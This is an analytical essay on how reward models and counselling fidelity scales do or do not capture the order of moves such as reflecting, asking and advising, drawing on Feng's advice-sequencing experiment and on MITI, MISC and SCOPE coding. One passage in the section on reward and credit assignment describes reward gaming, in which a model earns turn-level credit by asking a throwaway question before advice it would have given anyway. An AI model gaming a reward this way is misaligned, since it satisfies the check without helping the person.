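# Grading the order of conversational moves rather than individual responses

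## What it means to grade the order of moves

Someone helping another person with a problem mostly restates what the person has said, asks questions, passes on information or suggests what to do. Researchers call each of these acts a move. Counselling teachers care about the order of moves because a suggestion that a client welcomes after ten minutes of listening may grate in the first ten seconds. Language models now have many of these conversations too, and developers train them on scores, so it matters whether those scores take order into account.

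*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of newer methods, describes the standard training method of 2022 and 2023. Developers trained a scoring model on human preferences, then used it to give each response one score. Each training episode ended after a single response, so the score never covered a series of replies.

To study a series of replies, researchers first label what each utterance does, whatever its topic. This is called move coding. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) also puts function ahead of grammar, so a question that tests a client's rigid belief counts as a challenge and not just as an inquiry. A turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks, and it may hold several moves. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a guide for people who rate counselling sessions, gives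 the example "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" Raters split this into a reflection, which restates what the client said or meant, and a question. The trajectory is the full sequence of turns.

Much of the research on order concerns motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor tries to get the client to voice the reasons for change. It grew out of work with people who had alcohol problems. According to Tavistock and Portman's *What is motivational interviewing?*, the psychologist William Miller noticed that trying to convince, warn or shame people often had the opposite effect, and he named the alternative in a 1983 essay. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, distinguish change talk, which is what a client says in favour of changing, from sustain talk, which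 is what the client says against it. A client who says they want to drink less because drinking causes problems, but also that they like how it feels, has produced both. Lundahl and Burke report that more sustain talk predicts less change. Researchers can therefore measure what a client says straight after a move, months before they know whether the client stopped drinking.

### One conversation in two orders

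In an invented example, a man tells a helper that he drinks most evenings to unwind after work and has started to miss mornings. Over the next few minutes, the helper makes three replies. One is a reflection, "The drinking gets you through the evening, but then you miss the morning." One is a question, "What would you like your evenings to look like?" One is advice, "You could keep Monday to Thursday free of alcohol for a month." In the advice-last version, the helper reflects, asks and then advises, while in the advice-first version, the helper advises, asks and then reflects. The replies are worded identically in both versions, and in both the man murmurs something noncommittal between replies.

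Practitioners would mostly prefer to give advice last. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, cites a warning from the teaching literature that premature advice can be intrusive when the doctor has not made room to listen. Lundahl and Burke describe clients who respond to quick, overconfident advice with "Yeah, but", or who say "sure" and never come back. This evidence comes from professional experience rather than a controlled comparison, which is covered in "An experiment on when to give advice".

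Suppose three graders mark the two versions. The reply-only grader sees each reply by itself and marks it out of 5. The history grader also marks one reply at a time, but sees everything said before it. This grader gives the same marks as the reply-only grader, except that advice earns only 1 if the helper has not yet asked a question. The whole-conversation grader reads everything and gives a single mark out of 10.

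| Grader | Advice-last (reflect, question, advise) | Advice-first (advise, question, reflect) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |
| History | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Whole-conversation | 8 | 5 |

The top row is a tie because each mark depends only on the reply. The total is the sum of the marks for the reflection, the question and the advice, which is the same in any order. A better reply-only grader, with a longer rubric and finer marks, would still produce a tie.

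The history grader avoids the tie while still scoring turn by turn, and it deducts the two points from the reply that came too soon. The only history it needs is whether the helper has asked anything yet.

A grader that scores single replies can still take order into account if it is given the surrounding dialogue. *PSY-STEP* (2026), which concerns counselling dialogue systems, uses a language model as a judge. The judge receives a client profile, the dialogue so far and several candidates for the counsellor's next reply, and scores each candidate from 1 to 5. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies the very short responses that counsellors use to keep a client talking. Its judge receives the client's next utterance as well as the earlier dialogue, and rates from 0 to 5 how likely a reply is to interrupt the client.

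A judge that sees the whole conversation may still not grade the order of its moves. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) includes a judge that reads a complete counselling transcript and gives it one score from 0 to 4 for flow, based on coherence between consecutive turns, smooth transitions and natural phrasing. None of these criteria concerns when each kind of move came, so a fluent conversation that gives advice first could earn a 4. The judge in *CounselTraj* (2026) also sees the whole session, but its rubric comes closer to grading order. The rubric covers whether the session has a natural opening, gradual development and a proper closing, and it includes instructions to look out for abrupt advice and premature positive reframing. Unlike the *Graph2Counsel* criteria, these instructions bear on the drinking example.

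### Four things that go by the name of order

The history grader's exception is a rule about one move coming somewhere before another. Motivational interviewing has several such rules. Lundahl and Burke recommend asking the client's permission before giving advice, and they teach a longer pattern called Ask–Offer–Ask. The counsellor explores what the client already knows and thinks about the subject, offers an idea with permission, then asks how the idea fits. They suggest spending eight of every ten units of time on the opening Ask, one on permission and the offer, and one on the closing Ask, though they call this split untested.

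A stricter relation is one move coming directly after another. Researchers measure it with a transition probability, the share of times that one kind of move follows immediately on another. If a counsellor reflects 20 times and change talk comes next on 8 of those occasions, the transition probability from reflection to change talk is 8/20, or 0.4. "Somewhere before" and "directly before" can come apart even in three replies:

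| Sequence | Question somewhere before the advice? | Question directly before the advice? | Share of moves that are advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflect, question, advise | yes | yes | one third |
| question, reflect, advise | yes | no | one third |
| advise, question, reflect | no | no | one third |

Immediate order also exists inside a single turn. Lundahl and Burke give two versions of the same reflection to an ambivalent smoker. One ends on the health benefits of slowing down, and the other on how comforting smoking is. They advise ending on the side that favours change, because the client may then be more likely to continue with change talk. They offer this as clinical wisdom and do not insist on it. A reply-only grader could detect this kind of order, since both halves are in one reply, and would miss only the order between replies.

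Order can also refer to the stages of a session. Motivational interviewing has four tasks: engaging the client, agreeing on a focus, drawing out motivation and making a plan. Lundahl and Burke add that talk about why a client might change should come before talk about how. A stage is larger than a move, and the same moves appear in every stage. "How would drinking less benefit you?" belongs to motivation and "What have you tried before?" to planning, but a coder who only labels moves would label both "question". A helper can also follow a simple order rule, such as "no advice until a question has been asked", and still get the stages wrong, for example by asking one question in the first minute and then presenting their own plans for forty minutes.

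People also say "order" or "structure" when they mean proportions. The guideline that a counsellor should reflect more often than ask is about amounts, as are the behaviour counts of Moyers and colleagues, whose raters tally each instance of a behaviour throughout a recording. A measure captures order only if shuffling the helper's moves could change it, and shuffling cannot change a tally or a ratio of tallies.

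The proportion of each kind of move still affects measurements of order. If a helper gives one piece of advice and asks *n* questions in random order, the advice is equally likely to fall in any of *n* + 1 positions, only one of which comes before all the questions. The chance that at least one question precedes the advice is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50 per cent with one question and 90 per cent with nine. A helper who asks many questions will therefore look well ordered even when the order is random. Transition probabilities have the same weakness, because if half of a helper's moves are questions, about half of the moves just before advice will be questions by chance. A measurement is evidence of ordering only if it exceeds the figure that the proportions alone would produce.

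### Reward, return and credit assignment

Measuring order is one thing and training a model to produce it another. In reinforcement learning a model acts, receives a number, and changes so as to receive larger numbers in future. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the number that follows an action the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the episode:

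G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + R<sub>t+2</sub> + … + R<sub>T</sub>

Here *t* is the step at which the model acts, and *T* is the final step. The reward for an action arrives one step later, so the sum begins with the reward for the reply at step *t* and adds the rewards for all later replies.

With the history grader's marks as rewards, the advice-last version has rewards of 4, 4 and 3. Adding each reward to those after it gives returns of 11, 7 and 3. The advice-first version has rewards of 1, 4 and 4, and returns of 9, 8 and 4. Training on returns will therefore favour opening with the reflection, which has a return of 11, over opening with the advice, which has a return of 9. With the reply-only grader's marks, both openings have a return of 11, so training won't favour either.

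That last result depends on the example's artificial assumption that the later replies stay the same whatever came first. In a live conversation, early advice might lead the man to argue, and the helper's next replies might be worse as a result. That would lower the return on the opening, even though no single reward took account of order.

The whole-conversation grader gives no reward until the end, when it gives the advice-first version 5, so the hasty advice, the sensible question and the reflection all have a return of 5. These equal returns don't show which reply lowered the score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to a later result, and Zhang's survey treats it as the central bottleneck in training models over many turns. Zhang notes that in systems that use software tools over dozens of turns, one wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty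 as the dozens of correct steps after it. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support dialogues, likewise criticizes methods that collapse a dialogue into one reward. A model can still learn from such a reward, because over enough conversations the ones that open with advice will average lower scores than the rest, but it needs many more conversations to do so.

One response is to use both kinds of reward. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes sales agents that receive a reward at every turn, based on fixed rules about repetition, length and style, and a separate reward for the whole session. None of those rules covers when each kind of move should come, so the agents can learn about order only from the session reward, where credit is hardest to assign.

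The textbook chapter advises rewarding what one wants achieved rather than the way to achieve it. This is an argument against a turn-level reward for asking before advising, though one would be easy to add. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, a model that earns 3 points for advice after a question, and 1 point otherwise, may learn to ask "Beer or wine?" and then give the advice it would have given anyway. Anyone writing "ask before advising" as a checkable rule has to deal with such throwaway questions.

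The argument is weaker here than in chess, for two reasons. A chess game ends with a clear result within hours, while the result that matters for the man who drinks may take months to appear and may go unrecorded. Asking permission first may also be worthwhile in itself. Lundahl and Burke value the question partly because it leaves the choice with the client, which would be a reason to ask it even if the client drank no less afterwards.

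## An experiment on when to give advice

Bo Feng, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, tested the counselling teachers' warning about early advice by showing people the same advice at different points in a conversation. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, Feng (2014) argues for an "integrated model of advice-giving", in which a friend first offers emotional support, then asks about the problem, and only then advises. The experiment gives decent evidence that people prefer advice to come after the other two moves. The evidence that the full sequence is better than every alternative is weaker, partly because some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other.

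### Health visitors and new mothers

The questioning step goes back to a 1992 study by Heritage and Sefi, who worked from recordings of British health visitors, nurses who call on new mothers at home. *Introduction to advice in discourse* (Locher and Limberg, 2012) describes the five steps that Heritage and Sefi found. The nurse makes a first inquiry, the mother's answer hints at a problem, the nurse asks a more focused question, the mother gives details, and the nurse advises. This was the most elaborate pattern, and some conversations skipped steps. In an invented example, the nurse asks how the nights are going, and the mother says the baby wakes a lot. The nurse asks when the last feed is, the mother says seven o'clock, and the nurse suggests a later one.

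Some mothers acknowledged the advice as new to them, some only said "mm", and some replied that they knew it already. A question or two might have revealed that the last group didn't need the advice. In *Advice giving*, Heritage and Lindström returned to these home visits and noted that much of the advice may have caused tension between mother and nurse.

Recordings like these show how professionals lead up to advice, but not whether leading up to it works. Locher and Limberg point out that linguists don't generally check whether anyone took the advice.

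Their survey also includes settings where a slow approach has drawbacks. In HIV counselling sessions that Silverman and colleagues studied in 1992, some counsellors asked questions first and fitted the advice to the patient, while others just delivered information. Asking took longer, in sessions that were already short, and it meant discussing the patient's sex life. Delivering information avoided both problems, but the counsellor couldn't tell whether the patient had understood. Waring examined 74 pieces of advice that tutors volunteered to fellow graduate students. Tutors usually discussed problems with the organization of a whole paper before suggesting a solution, but they sometimes went straight to the advice when the problem was wording.

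Feng's model adds emotional support as the first step. Feng reasons that an upset person needs help with their feelings first, and that comfort makes the rest of the conversation friendlier. The helper then asks questions to find out whether the person needs advice and, if so, what advice would suit them. Without these questions, the helper may recommend something the person has already tried.

### Eleven versions of one conversation

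Feng recruited 572 students at two US universities and 540 at a university in northern China. Each student read one transcript of a conversation and imagined having it with a real friend. In half the versions the reader had failed an important exam, and in the other half the reader wanted a raise at an underpaid part-time job.

The friend's side of the conversation contained up to three moves: emotional support (E), problem inquiry and analysis (P) and advice (A). Feng wrote versions in eleven sequences (EPA, EAP, PAE, PEA, AEP, APE, EA, AE, PA, AP and A) and assigned readers to them at random. The advice was the same in every version.

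In the EPA version of the salary conversation, the friend first says the frustration is understandable and that the reader has worked hard. They then ask about normal pay for someone with the reader's qualifications and the company's policy on raises. Finally, the friend suggests talking to the boss, being "nice yet firm", and perhaps moving on if the company refuses.

Readers rated the quality of the advice on five items and their intention to follow it on three, all on scales from 1 to 7. To analyse the results, Feng grouped the sequences by where each preparatory move came relative to the advice.

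| Position of the move | Sequences | Advice quality | Intention to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support before advice | EPA, EAP, PEA, EA | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Emotional support after advice | PAE, AEP, APE, AE | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No emotional support | PA, AP, A | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Inquiry before advice | EPA, PAE, PEA, PA | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Inquiry after advice | EAP, AEP, APE, AP | 5.15 | 4.96 |
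| No inquiry | EA, AE, A | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Comparing these groups separates a move's position from its presence. Three of the four sequences with emotional support before the advice also contain inquiry, as do three of the four with emotional support after it, so the two groups contain the same moves in the same amounts and differ only in order. Intention is 0.12 higher when emotional support comes after the advice than when it is left out, and a further 0.38 higher when it comes before the advice. For inquiry, the corresponding differences are 0.14 and 0.32. Most of the benefit to intention therefore comes from where the move is placed.

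Each comparison includes a little of the other's effect. Two of the three sequences with emotional support before the advice also have inquiry before it, compared with one of the three with emotional support after the advice. If the two effects are additive, removing the overlap reduces the order effects on intention to about 0.32 for emotional support and 0.24 for inquiry.

These effects are small. Feng measures them with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For emotional support, it was 0.05 on quality and 0.03 on intention, and for inquiry, it was 0.04 and 0.02. Suppose we pick at random one reader who saw emotional support before the advice and one who saw it after. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the first reader would report the stronger intention about 59 per cent of the time, compared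 with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

Feng found no sign that the placement of emotional support mattered more in one country than in the other. Americans did rate advice accompanied by emotional support more highly than Chinese readers did (5.81 against 5.41), and Feng interprets this as a cultural difference in how much people value emotional support. But Americans gave higher quality ratings in general (5.72 against 5.25). The gap for advice with emotional support is slightly smaller than the overall gap, so it is not evidence that Americans care more about being comforted first.

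### Is the full sequence the best one?

Feng reports separate averages for only two of the eleven sequences. EPA scored 5.68 on quality and 6.11 on intention. PEA, which puts the questions before the comfort, scored 5.14 and 5.64. Both contain the same three moves and end with the advice, so the comparison isolates the order of comfort and questions. Putting comfort first scored about half a point higher on both measures. But this comparison can't show whether EPA beats sequences that put the advice earlier or leave out the questions.

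The four sequences that put emotional support before advice had an average quality score of 5.74. If equal numbers of people read each one, the four scores add up to 4 × 5.74 = 22.96. EPA and PEA account for 10.82 of that, which leaves 12.14 for EAP and EA. Their average is therefore 6.07, well above EPA's 5.68. It is reasonable to assume equal groups because the comparison of EPA with PEA involved 220 people, or about 110 per sequence, and the average across all eleven sequences was 101 people.

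Taken at face value, this undercuts the claim that the full sequence is best, because the two sequences that comfort first but don't ask before advising (EAP and EA) would produce the most highly rated advice. But the same calculation for intention to follow the advice gives EAP and EA an average of only 4.75, lower than the 4.81 for advice with no emotional support. It would be odd for readers to rate the advice in these two versions so highly and be so reluctant to follow it, especially as the two ratings generally rose and fell together.

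The two pairs of scores are probably swapped in the article. Quality is higher than intention in every comparison that Feng reports except those for EPA and PEA, where it is lower.

| | EPA | PEA | EAP and EA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, as printed | 5.68 | 5.14 | 6.07 |
| Intention, as printed | 6.11 | 5.64 | 4.75 |
| Quality, if the pairs are swapped | 6.11 | 5.64 | 5.61 |
| Intention, if the pairs are swapped | 5.68 | 5.14 | 5.21 |

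If the pairs are swapped, the full sequence leads by about half a point on both measures. It also leads PAE and PA, which by the same method average about 5.65 on quality and 5.15 on intention. This would fit Feng's statement that EPA did better than the alternatives, though by a small margin. But the swap is only an inference from the numbers, and an average of two sequences could hide one that did as well as EPA. EPA scores higher than PEA with or without the swap, because it has the higher score in both pairs.

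A second discrepancy affects the case for asking first. The same 1,112 people appear in both halves of the results table, so both halves should give the same overall average. For quality, weighting each row by its number of sequences gives 5.49 from the emotional support rows and 5.39 from the inquiry rows. The separate averages for the two countries also give 5.49. For intention, both halves give 5.04.

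The 5.15 for advice that came before inquiry is the figure most likely to be wrong. An average of about 5.4 would make the totals agree and fit the reported effect size of 0.04, whereas the printed averages imply one closer to 0.07. If the correct average is about 5.4, the benefit of asking before advising falls from 0.61 of a point on quality to about a third of a point, close to the 0.32 on intention.

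### What a scripted conversation can't show

The advice never changed, so its wording and content can't explain the differences in ratings. But the fixed script also removes the main practical reason for asking questions. In Feng's model, the helper asks to find out whether to advise and what to recommend. The friend in the transcript gives the same advice whatever the reader answers, so the ratings can only measure how the asking comes across. The experiment therefore resembles a helper who asks out of habit and then gives stock advice. A real helper who learned something from the answers might gain much more by asking.

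The inquiry in the sample conversation also includes an argument for the advice that follows. After learning that the reader earns less than the industry standard, the friend says that the company should know this and give the reader a raise. The effect of "inquiry" could therefore come partly from hearing this argument before the advice. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the questions, an experimenter would need a version in which the friend asks and listens without taking a side.

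Feng suggests several reasons why the experiment may understate the effect of order. The advice was already good, so preparation had less room to improve it. Readers had in effect asked for advice, since in both stories they say they don't know what to do. Preparation should matter more when nobody has asked. In that situation, motivational interviewing has the counsellor request permission before giving advice. The problems in the stories, a failed exam and a low wage, were also fairly mild compared with losing a job or having cancer.

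All of this is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and other features of the experiment could have the opposite effect. The participants were students imagining a problem, and Feng acknowledges that people may respond differently in real conversations, where they also care about politeness and how they look to others. Someone calmly reading a transcript can notice that the friend skipped the sympathy, but someone with a deadline tomorrow might prefer the friend to go straight to the advice.

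### Emotional support has the stronger record

Feng had already tested the model in a dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, in which 220 Chinese and 431 American students found advice more effective when it followed the proposed sequence. Feng's 2009 paper, with European American participants, also largely supported the model, except that advice after problem inquiry did no better than advice without it. In the 2014 experiment, advice after problem inquiry did better, but the effect was small and one quality score looks misprinted.

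A 2017 follow-up, *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions*, examined why these effects occur. Participants again read a conversation with a friend, then judged how much regard the friend showed for their "face", the self-image that people want others to respect, and whether the conversation went as such conversations normally should. Giving emotional support before advice worked at least partly by showing regard for positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of. Neither explanation accounted for the effect of placing inquiry first, and the study concludes that emotional support has the primary role in the model.

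Evidence from live conversations fits the idea that comfort makes advice seem more respectful. In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend and then rated the advice they had received. Better emotional support made the advice seem more polite, which affected how well people received it. But the study measured how good the support was, not when it came, so comfort given after the advice could also have contributed.

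*Advice Padded With Encouragement* (2020) added a fourth move, esteem support, which encourages people to believe in themselves. In experiments with 371 online workers and 364 students, a version that ended with this encouragement earned no higher ratings than the original EPA sequence or a version with the encouragement just before the advice. The second comparison, like Feng's of EPA and PEA, changed only the order of the moves, but this time the order made no detectable difference. The extra move may have added little because the model's emotional support already includes some encouragement. Feng's 2014 definition explicitly covers esteem support.

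This evidence is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model to ask before advising, because it better supports comforting before advising. The case for asking first depends more on what the helper might learn, and these experiments hold that fixed by design.

### Advice outside the laboratory

The full sequence seems to be rare in practice, at least online. *Identifying sequences of advice-giving in online military discussion forums* (McAninch, Wehrman and Abendschein, 2018) examined 916 supportive messages from 12 forums. Only 1 per cent of replies offered emotional support, then analysed the problem, then gave advice. People who asked for advice often received only advice, while those who used sad language were more likely to get emotional support first.

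This doesn't show whether what people write works. Forum posts are also a poor place to look for the model's middle step, asking questions, because the writer can't get an answer before finishing the post. The writer must either advise without knowing the answer or leave the advice for a later post, and a count of individual replies would miss a sequence spread over several posts. Language models that answer a long message in a single reply face the same constraint.

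The design of *Advice in Interaction* (MacGeorge and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing Feng's question in real life. In the study, 165 advice recipients talked over a problem with a friend, then rated the advice, their intention to follow it, the friend's helpfulness and their satisfaction with the conversation. The researchers set out to test how the amount and placement of problem-solving behaviour, which included advice, plans, offers and requests, affected these ratings. The abstract reports that advice, planning and requests had effects but doesn't give the direction of any placement effect, so it offers no clear evidence for or against Feng's order.

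Interviews with older people who visited nurses for preventive health consultations give a more positive picture of asking first. In *Experiences and views of older people on their participation*, participants described nurses who asked several questions about a topic instead of making proposals. They mostly took the resulting advice seriously and felt they had the final say. One woman didn't know that salt was making her retain fluid and raising her blood pressure. The nurse went through her diet with her before advising her to cut down. Here the questions helped the nurse find the right advice, as they are supposed to in Feng's model. But nobody assigned patients to different orders, and a nurse who asks careful questions may be better in other ways too.

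Even the best order has limited effects. *Advice Response Theory*, a set of meta-analyses of research on advice, found that the content of a message influenced people's intention to act more strongly than it influenced their view of the advice's quality. Politeness and the adviser's characteristics had more effect on perceived quality and on how well people coped. If emotional support works by making advice seem more respectful, it may improve a helper's ratings more than it changes what the other person does next.

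### When the adviser is an AI

Recent experiments with AI advisers mostly test what a reply should contain. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2025 study by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih in which adding emotional validation improved the outcomes of an AI system that helps people manage anger at work by seeing the situation differently. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* describes research in which adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful messages were, and clear, practical suggestions mattered most. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two systems had different jobs, but neither comparison kept the content the same while changing when the advice came.

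Other work, such as *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), compares complete replies. Experts rated answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 alongside highly upvoted answers from a self-discipline forum for qualities like warmth, competence and clarity. A model could win such a comparison for many reasons, so the effect of its order of moves would be hard to isolate.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) looks more directly at timing. Language models advised simulated help-seekers, and another model, GPT-5.4, read the full history of each conversation and counted instances of "premature problem-solving" and "rushing past emotion". The counts show how often GPT-5.4 labeled advice as premature. To find out whether waiting would have helped, researchers would have to repeat Feng's experiment with an AI adviser, keeping the advice the same and changing only its timing.

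They would also need a better outcome measure than intention. According to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), people act on what AI tells them about their personal problems, but their well-being doesn't improve as a result. So an order of moves that made people more willing to follow advice would be useful only if the advice was worth following.

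## How motivational interviewing scales record order

Feng wrote the conversations and so knew the order of the moves in advance. In real counselling, somebody has to listen to a recording and label what the counsellor did. Researchers who test motivational interviewing do this, in a process called fidelity coding, to check that counsellors actually used the method. Three of their instruments come from the same group at the University of New Mexico and share many definitions, but they differ in how much of the order they record.

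### From recording to codes

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity scale, or MITI, is the quickest of the three. Moyers and colleagues recommend a random 20-minute segment, which an experienced rater hears once. The rater tallies ten behaviours: giving information, asking a question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasizing the client's autonomy, persuading, persuading with permission, and confronting. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis. The rater also gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, for empathy, partnership, encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk. The rater does not code what the client says. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the developers' research centre, CASAA, attributes this to the scale's brevity.

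The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, or MISC, takes much longer to apply. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, describes three passes through the whole recording. In the first, the rater listens without stopping and gives seven global ratings. In the second, a rater divides the speech into utterances, each a complete thought. In the third, a rater gives every utterance one code, from 17 categories for the counsellor or from a separate set for the client's change talk, sustain talk and neutral remarks. This produces a list of codes in the order of the utterances.

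The third instrument is the Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges, or SCOPE. Martin, Moyers and colleagues leave out the global ratings and have raters use a transcript alongside the recording, in *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE)*. Raters first divide the speech into utterances, numbering the counsellor's and client's in a single series, and then code them in a second pass. Coders enter the codes in order so that software can analyse the sequence, according to the University of New Mexico's *Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (SCOPE)*.

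SCOPE's developers built it because the first version of the MISC did not record the order of behaviours. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) explains that raters had kept only a running total for each behaviour, so nobody could compare different points in a session. This mattered because Paul Amrhein, a co-author of the manual, had found that clients' commitment to change predicted later behaviour when they voiced it near the end of a session, but not at the beginning.

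The instruments also code a single turn differently. Suppose a counsellor offers a simple reflection, asks a closed question and then offers a complex reflection, all before the client speaks. A MISC 2.5 or SCOPE rater records three codes in that order. A MITI rater records one complex reflection and one question, because each code counts only once per turn and a complex reflection overrides a simple one.

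This loss of order comes more from the tally sheet than from the codes. A rater could list the same ten codes in the order they occur. In *Coding Interactions in Motivational Interviewing with Computer-Software*, Klonek, Quera and Kauffeld moved the MITI to software for researchers who study how sessions unfold, and found good to excellent agreement between raters on 14 conversations.

### Ten moves in two orders

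In a longer invented session, the man from the drinking example also mentions that he stopped for a month last spring. The counsellor then makes ten replies, and the man says a sentence or two after each. His answers are longer than "yeah" in this example because MITI raters generally treat replies separated only by a "yeah" as one turn.

| | Counsellor's reply | MITI code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You drink most evenings after work. | Simple reflection |
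| 2 | What would you like your evenings to look like? | Question |
| 3 | You're starting to wonder if the evenings are worth it. | Complex reflection |
| 4 | You've been missing mornings. | Simple reflection |
| 5 | How did you manage to stop last spring? | Question |
| 6 | It took real determination to stop for a month. | Affirm |
| 7 | Part of you misses how you felt that month. | Complex reflection |
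| 8 | Alcohol tends to disturb sleep later in the night. | Giving information |
| 9 | Could I suggest something that has helped other people? | Seeking collaboration |
| 10 | You could keep Monday to Thursday free of alcohol for a month. | Persuade with permission |

In the advice-last version, the replies come in the order shown. In the advice-first version, the counsellor opens with reply 10 and then gives the other nine in the same order.

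| MITI summary score | Advice last | Advice first | "Fair" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | 4:2 = 2:1 | 4:2 = 2:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Adherent moves (seek, affirm, emphasize autonomy) | 2 | 2 | none set | none set |
| Non-adherent moves (persuade, confront) | 0 | 1 | none set | none set |

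Both versions reach the "good" threshold for complex reflections and for the reflection-to-question ratio. Any of the 3,628,800 possible orders of these ten replies would too, because both scores depend only on totals. The versions differ only in the last row, where the opening advice now counts as persuading without permission. Moyers and colleagues set no threshold for that score, so the advice-first counsellor still meets every threshold based on counts.

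The two remaining summary scores each average two global ratings. The technical score uses the ratings for encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk, with thresholds of 3 for fair and 4 for good. The relational score uses partnership and empathy, with thresholds of 3.5 for fair and 4 for good. Averaging adds no information about order, so these scores can reflect order only if the rater considered it when assigning the ratings.

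The ratio stays the same only if the shuffle moves whole turns. If the counsellor asked both questions in one turn, a MITI rater would count one question, and the ratio would rise from 2:1 to 4:1. A counsellor could therefore improve the ratio by asking several questions together.

Researchers rely on these scores to evaluate training and to judge whether counsellors are proficient. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomized trial with US veterans' services and the military, used the MITI as its primary outcome. *The MIPAM trial*, on physical activity in older people, counted counsellors as proficient if they had more reflections than questions and median global ratings of 4. In their manual, Moyers and colleagues describe the proficiency thresholds as expert opinion without data to validate them, although elsewhere in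 the manual they say there is enough evidence to keep the two thresholds for reflections.

### The same advice with and without permission

The code for reply 10 changed because a rater has to know what surrounds a piece of advice before coding it. Moyers and colleagues give the example of a clinician who tells a parent about using a star chart to get a child to tidy up. Raters code the story as persuading if the clinician tells it without asking, but as persuading with permission if the clinician first asks whether the parent would like to hear it and the parent agrees.

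This rule depends less on order than on timing, because permission can come "before, during or after persuasion" as long as it is close in time. In another example, a clinician recommends insulin, then admits to not knowing whether the patient would consider it and asks for the patient's thoughts. Raters code this as persuading with permission, although the invitation comes last.

Permission given earlier in the session can also cover later advice. Moyers and colleagues describe a "condition of permission" that may last several minutes, so the clinician does not have to ask again before every suggestion. It can lapse if the clinician changes the subject, becomes more directive or starts prescribing a plan. In the advice-first version, the counsellor asks permission nine replies after giving the advice, which is too late to count. If the counsellor had immediately followed the advice with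 "but would that suit you?", a rater could have coded it as permitted.

Houck and colleagues have a stricter written rule. Their code for advice with permission requires "prior permission", which the client can give by asking for advice or agreeing to hear it. A disclaimer such as "This may or may not work for you" also counts. They don't say how long permission lasts. They tell raters to code a request for permission separately, as emphasizing the client's control, but confusingly also list "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" as an example of advice with permission.

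Martin and colleagues take a different approach in SCOPE. Asking permission has its own code, but advice gets the same code whether or not the client agreed to hear it. Both instruments also offer a summary percentage, which is the number of moves consistent with motivational interviewing divided by the number of consistent and inconsistent moves together. For the invented session, the results are:

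| Share of consistent moves | Advice last | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| MISC 2.5 | 9/9 = 100% | 8/9 = 89% |
| SCOPE | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |

The MISC figure includes the reflections, open questions, affirmation, request and advice, but not the information. Moving the advice to the front changes it from consistent to inconsistent. In SCOPE, only the affirmation and the request are consistent, and advice is inconsistent wherever it comes. SCOPE was designed to preserve order, but its summary score does not change when the advice moves. Martin and colleagues warn that such scores "cannot be used sequentially".

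SCOPE's list of codes still preserves the order, but extracting it takes a lot of data. SCOPE has 46 categories, so there are 46 × 46 = 2,116 possible pairs of consecutive codes. Martin and colleagues recommend having enough data for each pair to be expected at least three times by chance alone. That requires at least 6,348 transitions, but a one-hour session has only about 200 utterances. For a single session they suggest merging the codes into eight categories, which gives 64 pairs and requires 192 transitions. But this puts asking permission in the same category as affirming and supporting, and advice in the same category as confronting and warning, so nobody can tell from the merged codes whether the counsellor asked permission before advising.

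Researchers can keep the detailed codes by pooling sessions. Suppose a typical session of 200 utterances contains three requests for permission and four pieces of advice. By chance, advice would fall in a given position after a request about 3 × 4/200 = 0.06 times per session, so an expected count of three would require 50 sessions. Researchers would also need to look two steps ahead, since the client's "sure, go on" comes between the request and the advice.

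Asking permission before giving advice used to matter more to a MITI score. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* describes an earlier version that counted asking first as an adherent move and advising without permission as a non-adherent one. The percentage of adherent moves had its own proficiency thresholds, so a counsellor who advised without asking could fall below one. Moyers and colleagues dropped the percentage because it was uninformative, especially in sessions with no moves of either kind. This is a fair statistical reason, but the change removed the only threshold for counted moves that depended on asking first.

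### Sequences that counsellors learn

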